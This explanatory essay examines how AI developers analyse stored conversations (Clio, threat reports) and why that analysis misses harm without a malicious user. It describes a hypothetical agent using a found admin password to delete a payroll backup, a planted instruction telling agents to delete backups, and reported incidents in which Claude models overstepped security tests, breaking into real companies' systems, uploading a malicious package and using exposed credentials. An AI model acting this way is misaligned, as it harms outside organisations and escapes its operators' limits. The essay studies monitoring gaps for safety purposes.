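# AI risks without a malicious user: what developers' usage analysis misses and how else to find it

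## How developers analyse usage and judge user intent

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), store much of their users' interactions with their models. Usage analysis is the study of these stored interactions by classifying them, clustering similar ones or having staff read a selection. Developers do it to learn what people want from the product and to improve safety. For safety, they mostly look for misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. They therefore need to establish user intent, meaning what the person giving the instructions wants to bring about.

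*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case that fits this approach well. A member of a scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. The harm starts with the user, and once the company knows what the screen is for, it knows what to do about the account. Suppose instead that an office manager asks an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line) to free up space on the company's server. The agent runs into a permission error, finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and deletes the only backup of the payroll. Nobody asked for or wanted this, so banning the manager would achieve nothing. An analyst who sorts conversations by user request would file this one under server maintenance.

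### How Clio turns transcripts into findings

Developers analyse usage through transcripts, each of which is the stored record of one conversation or one agent run. The simplest transcripts alternate between a person's messages and a model's replies. Transcripts can also include images, metadata, the model's calls to outside tools, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction an app's operator gives the model before the user writes anything.

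Developers receive millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many are private. In December 2024, Anthropic published its solution, a system called Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"). Claude models read the conversations, so that analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system down to the wording of its prompts, which makes it the best documented example of its kind.

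Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation in a sample. Ordinary code counts some of them, such as the number of turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, supplies others by answering a question about the conversation. For the main facet, the question was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the designers began the answer for the model with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The instructions limited the answer to two sentences and told the model to leave out names and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

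Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers computed so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists into k clusters. It places k centres among them, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

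To describe a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 closest summaries from outside, then writes a short description and a name that fit the first set but not the second. For the request facet, the name must be a command, such as "Help me find a new job". Clusters with too few accounts or conversations are discarded, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information.

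Since a run can produce thousands of clusters, Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader headings, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting heading and renames the headings to match their contents. It then repeats the process on the headings. In one example, a person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. That conversation was placed in a cluster on language model development, which fell under machine learning and then under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The same top heading included a question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

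The most important choice in this pipeline is which question to ask about each conversation. The embedding model receives only the answer, so two conversations count as similar only in the respect that the question asked about. If the question is about the user's request, conversations with similar requests lie close together. Clio's designers point out that one could ask about the user's prompting style instead, which would place different conversations close together.

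Clio is good at identifying what conversations are about. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial transcripts with known topics, and it put 94% in the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on artificial transcripts about harmful subjects. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the requests. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

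The published findings on general use came from a million conversations on the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, during one week of October 2024. Coding was the most common use, with web and mobile app development alone making up over a tenth of the total. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who used the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. This is a serious omission for the payroll example, since many of the agents that companies set up for themselves run through the API.

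### Safety runs and the concern score

Anthropic runs "a different version of Clio" for safety work, according to its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* This version drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, includes some API traffic, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Designated reviewers read the conversations in clusters that look suspicious. In 2024 Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

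These runs found abuse that a reader of single conversations could not have recognised. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), dates this to late September of that year. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught several schemes that a search for matching text would have missed. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, it also ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so, to look for harms that nobody had thought to test for. The method can therefore cover agents, provided that someone runs it on their conversations.

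Anthropic used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers, which are programs that assign transcripts to categories or give them scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). For every cluster, the researchers then compared the average score with the share of conversations that the existing classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was r = 0.71, which means that about half of the variation in flag rates was associated with variation in average concern scores (r² ≈ 0.5).

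The other half was useful because it showed the classifiers' mistakes. They flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, probably because résumés are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage their monsters do. They also often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked only for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

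It is less clear how far one can trust the concern score itself. Tamkin and colleagues used it as the ground truth for judging the classifiers because its ranking of 200 conversations had agreed well with human reviewers' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.84). But safety systems had already flagged half of those conversations, and agreement is easier to reach on a sample with so many clear cases at both ends. The correlation of 0.71 also compares averages over clusters, so it does not show how often the two methods agree on a given conversation. Both methods look for much the same thing. The scale's examples range from a chat about favourite books, through a heated political debate and thoughts of self-harm, to explicit threats of violence. These are all things a user might type, so a model guided by them might well give the deleted payroll backup a 1.

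### Changes since 2024

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on a pilot with outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026). Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the model evaluator METR, each used the system to answer their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), researchers can now ask multiple-choice and numeric questions, whose answers the system counts, as well as open questions, whose answers it clusters. They can ask about the model as well as the user, for instance whether the assistant pushes back at any point. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations.

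So the tool can analyse more than requests, but there is less evidence that it does so accurately. Anthropic warns that its 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics, and that the original study did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. If a question asks for a fault in every conversation, the tool will report one, however small. Anthropic withdrew one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters. Two runs on the same data also divide it differently, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, not cluster size, to measure how common something is. Outside researchers never see the conversations, so they have little chance of catching such errors.

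Usage analysis has expanded more in the questions it covers than in the users it includes. The pilot again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and the Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Much of the outside work on such systems concerns privacy. *Urania* (2025) is a similar pipeline with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can alter the output. It reports only keywords that several conversations share. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tries, as an attacker would, to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters of the 2026 pilot and failed, but it linked one cluster to a particular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of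 users per cluster. A higher minimum is reasonable for published research, but unusual events will disappear from the results more often.

### What misuse investigations produce

Misuse analysis uses clusters and classifier flags as leads. Its end product is the threat report, in which a developer describes the operations it has shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage and weapons software.

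A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as members. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins to keep talking. The apps advertised their members as entirely human, but only about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid to do things Claude could not, such as live video calls.

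The deception was, in Anthropic's words, "not visible from inside any exchange", and the system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, even where it had noted the harm in its written reasoning. The evidence of fraud came from developer documentation, which described a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app, and from other parts of the software, which recorded which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

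Investigators also judge intent in other cases by connecting activity that a person has kept separate. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for routine supplier lookups and quote requests, but the same account also held briefings to the manager's director that described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. A weapons group in Yemen split its work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal its purpose. Anthropic says that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor.

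In some fields, even the combined record does not show what a user intends. The same computations on toxins can help develop a painkiller or a weapon. In two such cases, Anthropic's biological classifier allowed most of the work, as its designers had intended, and the company does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It concludes that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical work of this kind, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose legitimacy it has checked. The judgement then depends more on who the user is and where they work than on the transcript.

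OpenAI's investigations are similar. Its Cambodian case began with a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers, who also posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, had used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims on other platforms. OpenAI inferred from their conversations that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the scammers' mentions of losses of thousands of dollars. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described another Cambodian network, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia that combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. Tips matter because such activity is seldom limited to one platform and does not always use only one AI model, as the company noted in a summary of that work, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

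Threat reports are good evidence that particular crimes happened and that a developer stopped the use of its own systems in them. They don't show how common such crimes are, because companies pick the most notable cases. Investigators succeed by adding context, such as other sessions, linked accounts or a tip from a competitor, until they find a hidden purpose. Better classifiers and more data-sharing would let them do this more often. In the payroll example, the same methods would find no malicious intent, because the office manager only wanted some disk space.

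### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

A common division of AI risks makes room for such cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is what is here called misuse, and takes in scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. (The European Union's AI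 Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

The payroll agent belongs under malfunction, though the word can mislead, because nothing in the agent broke and it had all the ability it needed. It did something that neither its developer nor its user intended, which is misaligned behaviour. The result was model-originated harm, meaning harm from what a model chose to do, where no user asked for it or wanted it. An invented footnote is also a malfunction, but usually one caused by a lack of ability. In both cases, an analyst may be able to find the evidence in the model's side of the transcript.

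With systemic risks, there may be no passage that shows the harm. The category also includes harms that call for different kinds of evidence. Bengio and colleagues define it by how widely society has deployed AI, yet one person can lose a skill by relying on a model even if nobody else uses it. What an analyst would have to measure depends on how harm that is negligible or absent in each interaction becomes substantial.

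Harm can build up within one person over time. A student who asks for the solution to an assigned problem gets a correct, clear answer and is better off that evening. After 200 such evenings, the student may be unable to solve a problem alone. No single answer caused this harm, which comes from the practice the student missed, so adding up the value of all 200 answers would still give a positive total.

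Small harms can also add up across many people. An assistant might lean slightly towards investment funds whose yearly fee is 0.1 percentage points higher than necessary. A saver with $10,000 in one of these funds would lose $10 a year and not notice. Ten million such savers would lose $100 million a year in total. In this case each conversation does contain some of the harm, but too little for a reviewer to think it worth flagging.

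The hardest kind of risk to picture comes from how people's choices relate to one another. Suppose that 100 analysts forecast the price of a commodity, that each typically misses by $10, and that their errors are unbiased and independent. The average of their forecasts will typically miss by only $1, because the errors largely cancel. If they all start consulting the same model, their errors become more alike. When each forecast has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.25, the average now misses by about $5, although no analyst has become less accurate. Even if the model cut each analyst's typical miss to $8, the average would still miss by about $4. Every transcript could therefore show a satisfied user and an accurate answer while the group's collective judgement got worse.

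Each kind of aggregation requires different records. To track one person's skill, an analyst has to link that person's sessions over months and find out how well they perform without the model. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each Insights study and has not so far supported research that follows the same users over time. For the fund fees, a single large sample could be enough if the classifier can detect a very slight bias. The forecasters would require comparison across people, which Clio can do. Similarities between accounts exposed the keyword spammers and suggested that a single actor was behind them. But when thousands of unconnected people ask a model similar questions and get similar answers, the resulting cluster looks like a popular use of the product.

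## Why harm without a malicious user can leave no trace in usage analysis

Usage analysis can miss a hazard even when every classifier works as its designers intended. For example, a cluster of popular requests looks the same whether or not the answers are making people's judgements more alike. A strict test for this failure is whether the analysis *registers* the hazard, meaning that its clusters, counts or flags would differ depending on whether the hazard is present, with everything else held fixed.

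If analysts have Clio describe the user's overall request, they get something like "free up space on a server" whether the agent deleted the payroll backup or only some old log files. Their analysis therefore does not show the loss of the backup.

An analysis can register a hazard, meaning that its output differs when the hazard is present, even if the difference is too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 1% of all conversations without the harm and 1.0089% with it. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.02 percentage points, more than twice the difference the harm makes. A larger sample would help here, but no sample is large enough if the analysis does not register the hazard at all.

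### Five conditions

For an analysis of logs to register a hazard, five conditions have to hold:

- Coverage: the relevant transcripts are in the data.
- Question: somebody has the classifier look for the hazard, or for something that changes with it.
- Unit: the hazard shows in whatever the analysts examine at one time, such as a message, a conversation or an account.
- Outcome: the harm, or a reliable sign of it, is in the record.
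- Comparison: there is something to compare the record with.

This list reorders and adds to the limitations that Tamkin and colleagues state for Clio. They separate operational limitations, which better models and prompts could reduce, from fundamental ones that come with the design. The operational limitations are that the summarising model can invent details or miss sarcasm, the clustering handles unusual topics poorly, and a broad label can hide what a cluster contains. Because of such errors, and because abusers may try to evade the system, they say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and they treat its findings as leads to check. The five fundamental limitations concern intent, what happens outside the conversation, privacy, other AI systems and rare events.

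Usage analysis can miss harm because developers can analyse only the data they keep and choose to include. The payroll agent may well have run through the API, which neither the published Clio results nor the 2026 pilot included. Anthropic's safety runs include some API traffic, but they exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Consumer plans are better covered because Anthropic keeps their inputs and outputs, though only for a limited time. Tamkin and colleagues warn that findings from Claude.ai may not hold for other AI systems, which have different abilities and users.

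Some misbehaviour never enters customer traffic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. These happened while Anthropic was testing Claude or using it for its own work, so no study of customers' conversations could have found them.

The question condition can fail while coverage is excellent. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and requests that violated the company's election policies appeared in about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Now suppose that Claude had leaned slightly towards one party whenever somebody asked where the candidates stood on an issue. Both figures would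 have been the same, because both describe what people asked for. (Anthropic also measures political bias, but that is a separate question and takes a separate analysis.)

Clio's designers concede that it cannot definitively establish what a user intends. People may misstate their purpose, or spread a plan over requests to several models. This limitation matters a great deal for detecting misuse, but it hardly matters for the payroll backup. The office manager wants more disk space in both versions of the story, so knowing that intent would not help an analyst tell them apart.

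Descriptions of requests can include a little of the model's conduct. Clio's instructions give sample summaries to imitate. In one, a dishwasher repair "took several attempts to get the right answer", and in another the AI system refused. The summary of the manager's request might therefore contain some sign of the deletion, but nobody could rely on that.

Analysts can miss harm when they examine too small a unit of usage. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and one click looks the same either way. The student who gets 200 homework solutions is hard to detect for the same reason, though no fraud is involved, because each evening looks like good tutoring.

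The unit of analysis can also be too large. Clio reports patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare events, even very consequential ones. One deleted backup would not show up among thousands of routine clean-up jobs. Clio's privacy protections limit the detail further and can hide important clusters. Clio also puts each conversation in just one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

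Clio can miss harmful outcomes because it covers conversations and not what people do after them. If the student fails an exam in June, the transcripts from the previous winter won't show it. Anthropic gave this limitation as its reason for interviewing people directly. When Anthropic (2025) had a Claude-based tool interview professionals about their work, 65% described AI's main role as collaborating with them and 35% as doing the task for them. The company's analysis of Claude conversations had classed 47% of tasks as collaboration and 49% as automation. The two samples may differ, people may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, or they may like to think they are more involved than they are. Neither the interviews nor the logs can show which explanation is correct.

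The payroll case is easier in this respect because the transcript includes the command that deleted the backup, though it does not show that no other copy existed. For effects on people, analysts often have only indirect signs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a detector that checks AI responses for risk factors for psychological harm, and cautions that a detection is not evidence that any particular user was harmed.

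Even a full record of outcomes may not reveal dependence, which means that a person functions worse than they would have if they had not come to rely on the AI system. Suppose two students have identical chat transcripts and both score 50 out of 100 in the exam. Without the model, the first would have practised alone and scored 80, while the second would have skipped the practice and still scored 50. Relying on the model lowered only the first student's score, but their records are identical. An analyst needs some evidence of what would have happened without the model, such as a control group.

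Clio's stated limitations do not cover this problem separately, but researchers run into it whenever they study logs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. It found some harms alongside the recurring behaviours it studied, but could not establish that the behaviours caused them. In the payroll backup case, by contrast, the cause is clear, because the file would still exist if the agent had left it alone.

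### Two worlds with the same conversations

The unit condition can fail completely. Suppose a thousand people, each about to open a café, ask the same model for a name, and there are ten equally good names. In world A, the model draws a name separately for each person, and each name has a probability of 1/10. In world B, it draws a single name with the same probabilities and gives it to everybody. Nobody in either world means any harm or gets a bad name, but in world B all thousand cafés may end up with the same name.

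Now choose any method of scoring conversations one at a time. Let s(x, y) be the score of a conversation with request x and answer y. Each person has a 1/10 chance of getting each name in both worlds, so the expected score of that person's conversation is

(1/10) × [s(x, y₁) + s(x, y₂) + … + s(x, y₁₀)]

in world A and in world B. The expected average over all thousand conversations is the average of these expected scores. That rule holds whether or not the draws are independent, so the expected average is also the same in both worlds. It makes no difference whether the score measures the user's intent, the quality of the answer or political bias.

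The two worlds differ when conversations are compared in pairs. Two people get the same name with probability 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10 in world A, and always in world B. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. In world A, 49,950 of those pairs match on average, while in world B all of them do.

The result applies to the *expected* average, but the actual average can differ between the two worlds. If the score were the length of the name, the average in world B would equal the length of whichever name the model drew. In world A it would stay close to the mean length of all ten names, and its standard deviation across repeated runs would be about 32 times smaller than in world B (roughly the square root of 1,000). But an analyst who sees only one average can't tell whether it is unusual without knowing the ten names beforehand. If the score measures quality, the two worlds give the same average, because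 all ten names score the same.

A reviewer who reads one conversation therefore learns nothing about which world it came from. Reading a second helps, because two conversations are ten times as likely to give the same name in world B as in world A. Five conversations are 10,000 times as likely to all give the same name in world B as in world A. Comparing answers takes little effort, but somebody has to think of doing it.

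In principle, world B would stand out immediately if developers clustered the answers instead of the requests. But Clio's standard instructions tell the summarising model to leave out proper nouns, so every summary in both worlds might read "the assistant suggested a name for a café". Counting identical answers would work better.

From that count, the analyst would know that everybody received the same name, but not how many people used it or how much variety there would have been without the model. If café owners used to copy names from the same few magazines, half of all pairs might have matched already. Homogenization is a *fall* in variety, so measuring it requires comparing with an earlier period or a separate group of people. The data also leaves out customers of other developers, whose models may favour the same name. And uniform answers are not always bad, since a thousand adults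 who ask for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller should all get the same number.

### Testing the argument

The five conditions seem to support a sweeping conclusion, that usage analysis is *structurally* unable to register harm without a malicious user, so that no improvement to the method would help. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. An analysis of logs registers a hazard only if coverage, question, unit, outcome and comparison are all in order.
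2. When developers organise the analysis around what users want, at least one of these conditions fails for every harm without a malicious user.
3. Developers cannot repair the failures by working harder on the logs.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of registering. Analysts compute their output from records, so anything that doesn't change the records can't change the output. But the conditions have to be interpreted broadly. An imperfect sign of harm is still some evidence, and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened requires extra evidence only when the answer isn't obvious.

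Premise 2 is true at the moment of harm but less so afterwards. The office manager may come back the next morning and ask how to recover a payroll file. Even an analysis of requests would then contain a sign that something went wrong, although anyone reading it would have little reason to suspect the agent. A student who has stopped learning might begin to ask for simpler explanations. Such signs are late, faint and easy to confuse with changes in who uses the product. If people never notice a harm, as with the forecasters whose errors have become more alike, there may be no such sign.

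Premise 3 is the weakest, and how badly it fails depends on the condition.

A new classifier can look for harm that doesn't depend on the user's intent. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the detector in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* ignores the user's messages when it scores a response. But new classifiers can also introduce new errors. Clio's prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, and Anthropic cautions that ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, and that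 some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Better testing should reduce these measurement errors.

Asking about a hazard is harder when nobody has thought of it. Sumers and colleagues made some progress by telling a model to flag overtly harmful use even when it did not fit their list of harms. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list had not covered. This is encouraging, but such attempts are much easier to recognize as dangerous than a backup lost during routine maintenance.

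Wider logging can close some of the gaps in coverage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a scheme to store the data for misuse detection in the customer's own cloud account. The scheme is meant to cover Claude Code, Claude Enterprise and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it might include a payroll agent. Anthropic lists autonomous misbehaviour among the dangers of its newer models, but it presents the scheme as a way to detect misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. A customer could then find its own lost backup, but anyone would probably find it harder to spot a pattern of similar losses across 50 companies.

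No developer can log conversations with a competitor's model, or with a model that people run on their own computers. Even a developer's own records take work to assemble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained an incident.

Linking conversations can partly satisfy the unit condition. In Sumers and colleagues' method, a model compresses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that points human reviewers to particular interactions. Staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough for deciding whether use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The same method could in principle follow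 a student through 200 evenings of homework. However, the second stage can't recover anything the first summary omits. The designers asked for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as language. To study dependence, they would also need to ask whether the student had attempted the problem before turning to the model.

Following users over time would reduce their privacy. Anthropic checks each research release against three criteria: the data should not contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Each study uses a new random sample, so an attacker gains little by combining studies. Anthropic says it would have to revisit this reasoning if it ever supported research that follows users over time. A year of one person's questions about a divorce, a rash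 and a difficult employer would nearly identify them, even without a name.

Summaries can still expose private information. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of how much private information leaks into descriptions of clusters, gives the example of an email address that surfaces under the topic of side effects from anxiety medication. Anyone who knows whose address it is can connect that person with a mental health concern. *CanaryBench* also points out that people may stop asking for help with sensitive problems if companies publish narrow or stigmatising summaries. A developer could keep linked records internal and restrict access, as Anthropic does in its safety work, but then outsiders would have to take the developer's findings on trust.

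Outcomes and comparisons mostly require evidence from outside the logs. A transcript may contain an outcome, such as a deleted file or a user's complaint about bad advice, but complaints give at best a minimum, because people who follow bad advice may never return to mention it. METR has also tried to build a comparison from logs. It had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI and compared the estimates with the time users actually spent. To check the estimates, METR still needed data from outside the logs, and found that they correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers.

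Developers could also randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the results. This would provide a real control group and might show, for example, that one version leads people to ask for complete solutions more often. Such an experiment goes beyond analysing stored conversations, because the developer has to intervene before they take place. It also compares only one model with another, whereas the most important group for questions about lost skills is people who use no model, and they leave no transcripts.

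For the cases used so far, this is roughly what an analyst would need:

| Case | Coverage | Question | Unit | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | Business and API traffic | What did the agent do beyond its instructions? | One agent run | The deletion, which is in the transcript | None beyond common sense |
| Student | The student's use of every model | Did the student try the problem first? | One person over months | A test without the model | Similar students who practised alone |
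| Fund fees | Conversations about investing | Which funds does the model recommend? | One large sample | What savers actually bought | Fees of equivalent funds |
| Forecasters | Users of all the models involved | What forecast did the model give? | Many users at once | The forecasts they submitted and the later price | Forecasts made without the model |

A developer could collect everything in the payroll row itself if its customers agreed. Checking for harm to the student or the forecasters would require tests, market data or control groups that no log contains. This does not mean they were harmed, because an analysis that would look the same with or without a harm is not evidence either way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that attention to catastrophes and identifiable incidents can lead people to overlook harm that accumulates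 through daily use. But it treats such harm as something to investigate, and calls for data on outcomes and careful causal inference instead of assuming that repeated use is bad for people.

"Structurally unable" is therefore too strong for usage analysis as a whole. It is accurate for an analysis that reduces each conversation to what the user wanted, but a developer can change that design and would then have a fair chance of finding the payroll agent. Identical café names also leave a trace in the logs, though only a comparison between users reveals it. The phrase is fully accurate when the harm is that people do worse outside the chat than they would have done without it, and nothing in their conversations varies with that difference. For example, a developer could read every conversation perfectly and still not learn whether the student would have passed without the chat.

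## Misaligned behaviour during legitimate tasks

An agent can cause harm while doing the job it was given, but not all such harm comes from misaligned behaviour. When a payroll backup disappears, an investigator also has to consider misuse, honest error, lack of ability, and instructions that an outsider planted for the agent to read.

Misuse requires a person who wants the harm. If the office manager had told the agent to destroy the payroll records before an audit, the agent might have run exactly the same commands, but the manager would be to blame. The case is harder if the manager says "I don't care how you do it", because this manager never wanted to lose the backup but agreed in advance to almost anything. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar line when it assessed the risk of sabotage by its models, covering threats caused largely by a model's own actions and excluding those in which deliberate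 human harm plays a central role. By that standard, the careless manager's case is model-originated harm, because the agent chose to destroy the backup.

In an honest error, the agent acts on a false belief that it had good reason to hold. For example, it might delete a folder that somebody had labelled "old copies, safe to delete". The error is harder to call honest if the files had changed the night before and the agent saw the date but did not check. During 2026, Anthropic changed its view of how much contrary evidence an agent can ignore before a mistake becomes misconduct, as described below.

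If an agent misreads a date format and deletes this year's backup instead of last year's, the right explanation is lack of ability, because a more capable model with the same aims would have got it right. But if the agent can't tell which files matter and guesses when it could have asked, lack of ability explains only why the guess was wrong. The agent's choice to guess rather than ask needs another explanation.

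An outsider can also plant instructions, for instance by writing in a text file that any AI agent reading it should delete the backups. The outsider is malicious but the user is not, so an analyst who looks only at the user's intent will miss the attack. The borderline case is an agent that follows a message another agent left while working on its own task. Nobody meant any harm, but the instructions did not come from the user. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents influenced one another in this way.

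### Four security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during four legitimate security tests. Developers need to know how good a model is at hacking before they release it, so they give it "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model plays an attacker and has to retrieve a piece of secret information (the flag) from a simulated machine. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No prompt listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

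Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

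Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these companies exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

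During an exercise, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5 could not reach its fictional target. It then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it determined that the system was unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

The remaining incident happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but does not think it was more severe.

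The four incidents consist of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to Anthropic, the models pursued only the exercise, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before publishing its first account, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

A faulty network setting let the models reach the internet in these tests, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test without that fault. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave it internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

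### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had stored the evidence for months before anybody looked for it. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find so few runs, since a random 1% sample would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the seven.

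The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found the first three incidents within a day. It used an "agentic search", in which a model looks through the records for relevant material. Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate, staff found a set from runs with internet access that the search had missed. The January incident was in that set and was by then seven months old. Even a better reviewer could not have recognised it in July, because the search had left out those transcripts.

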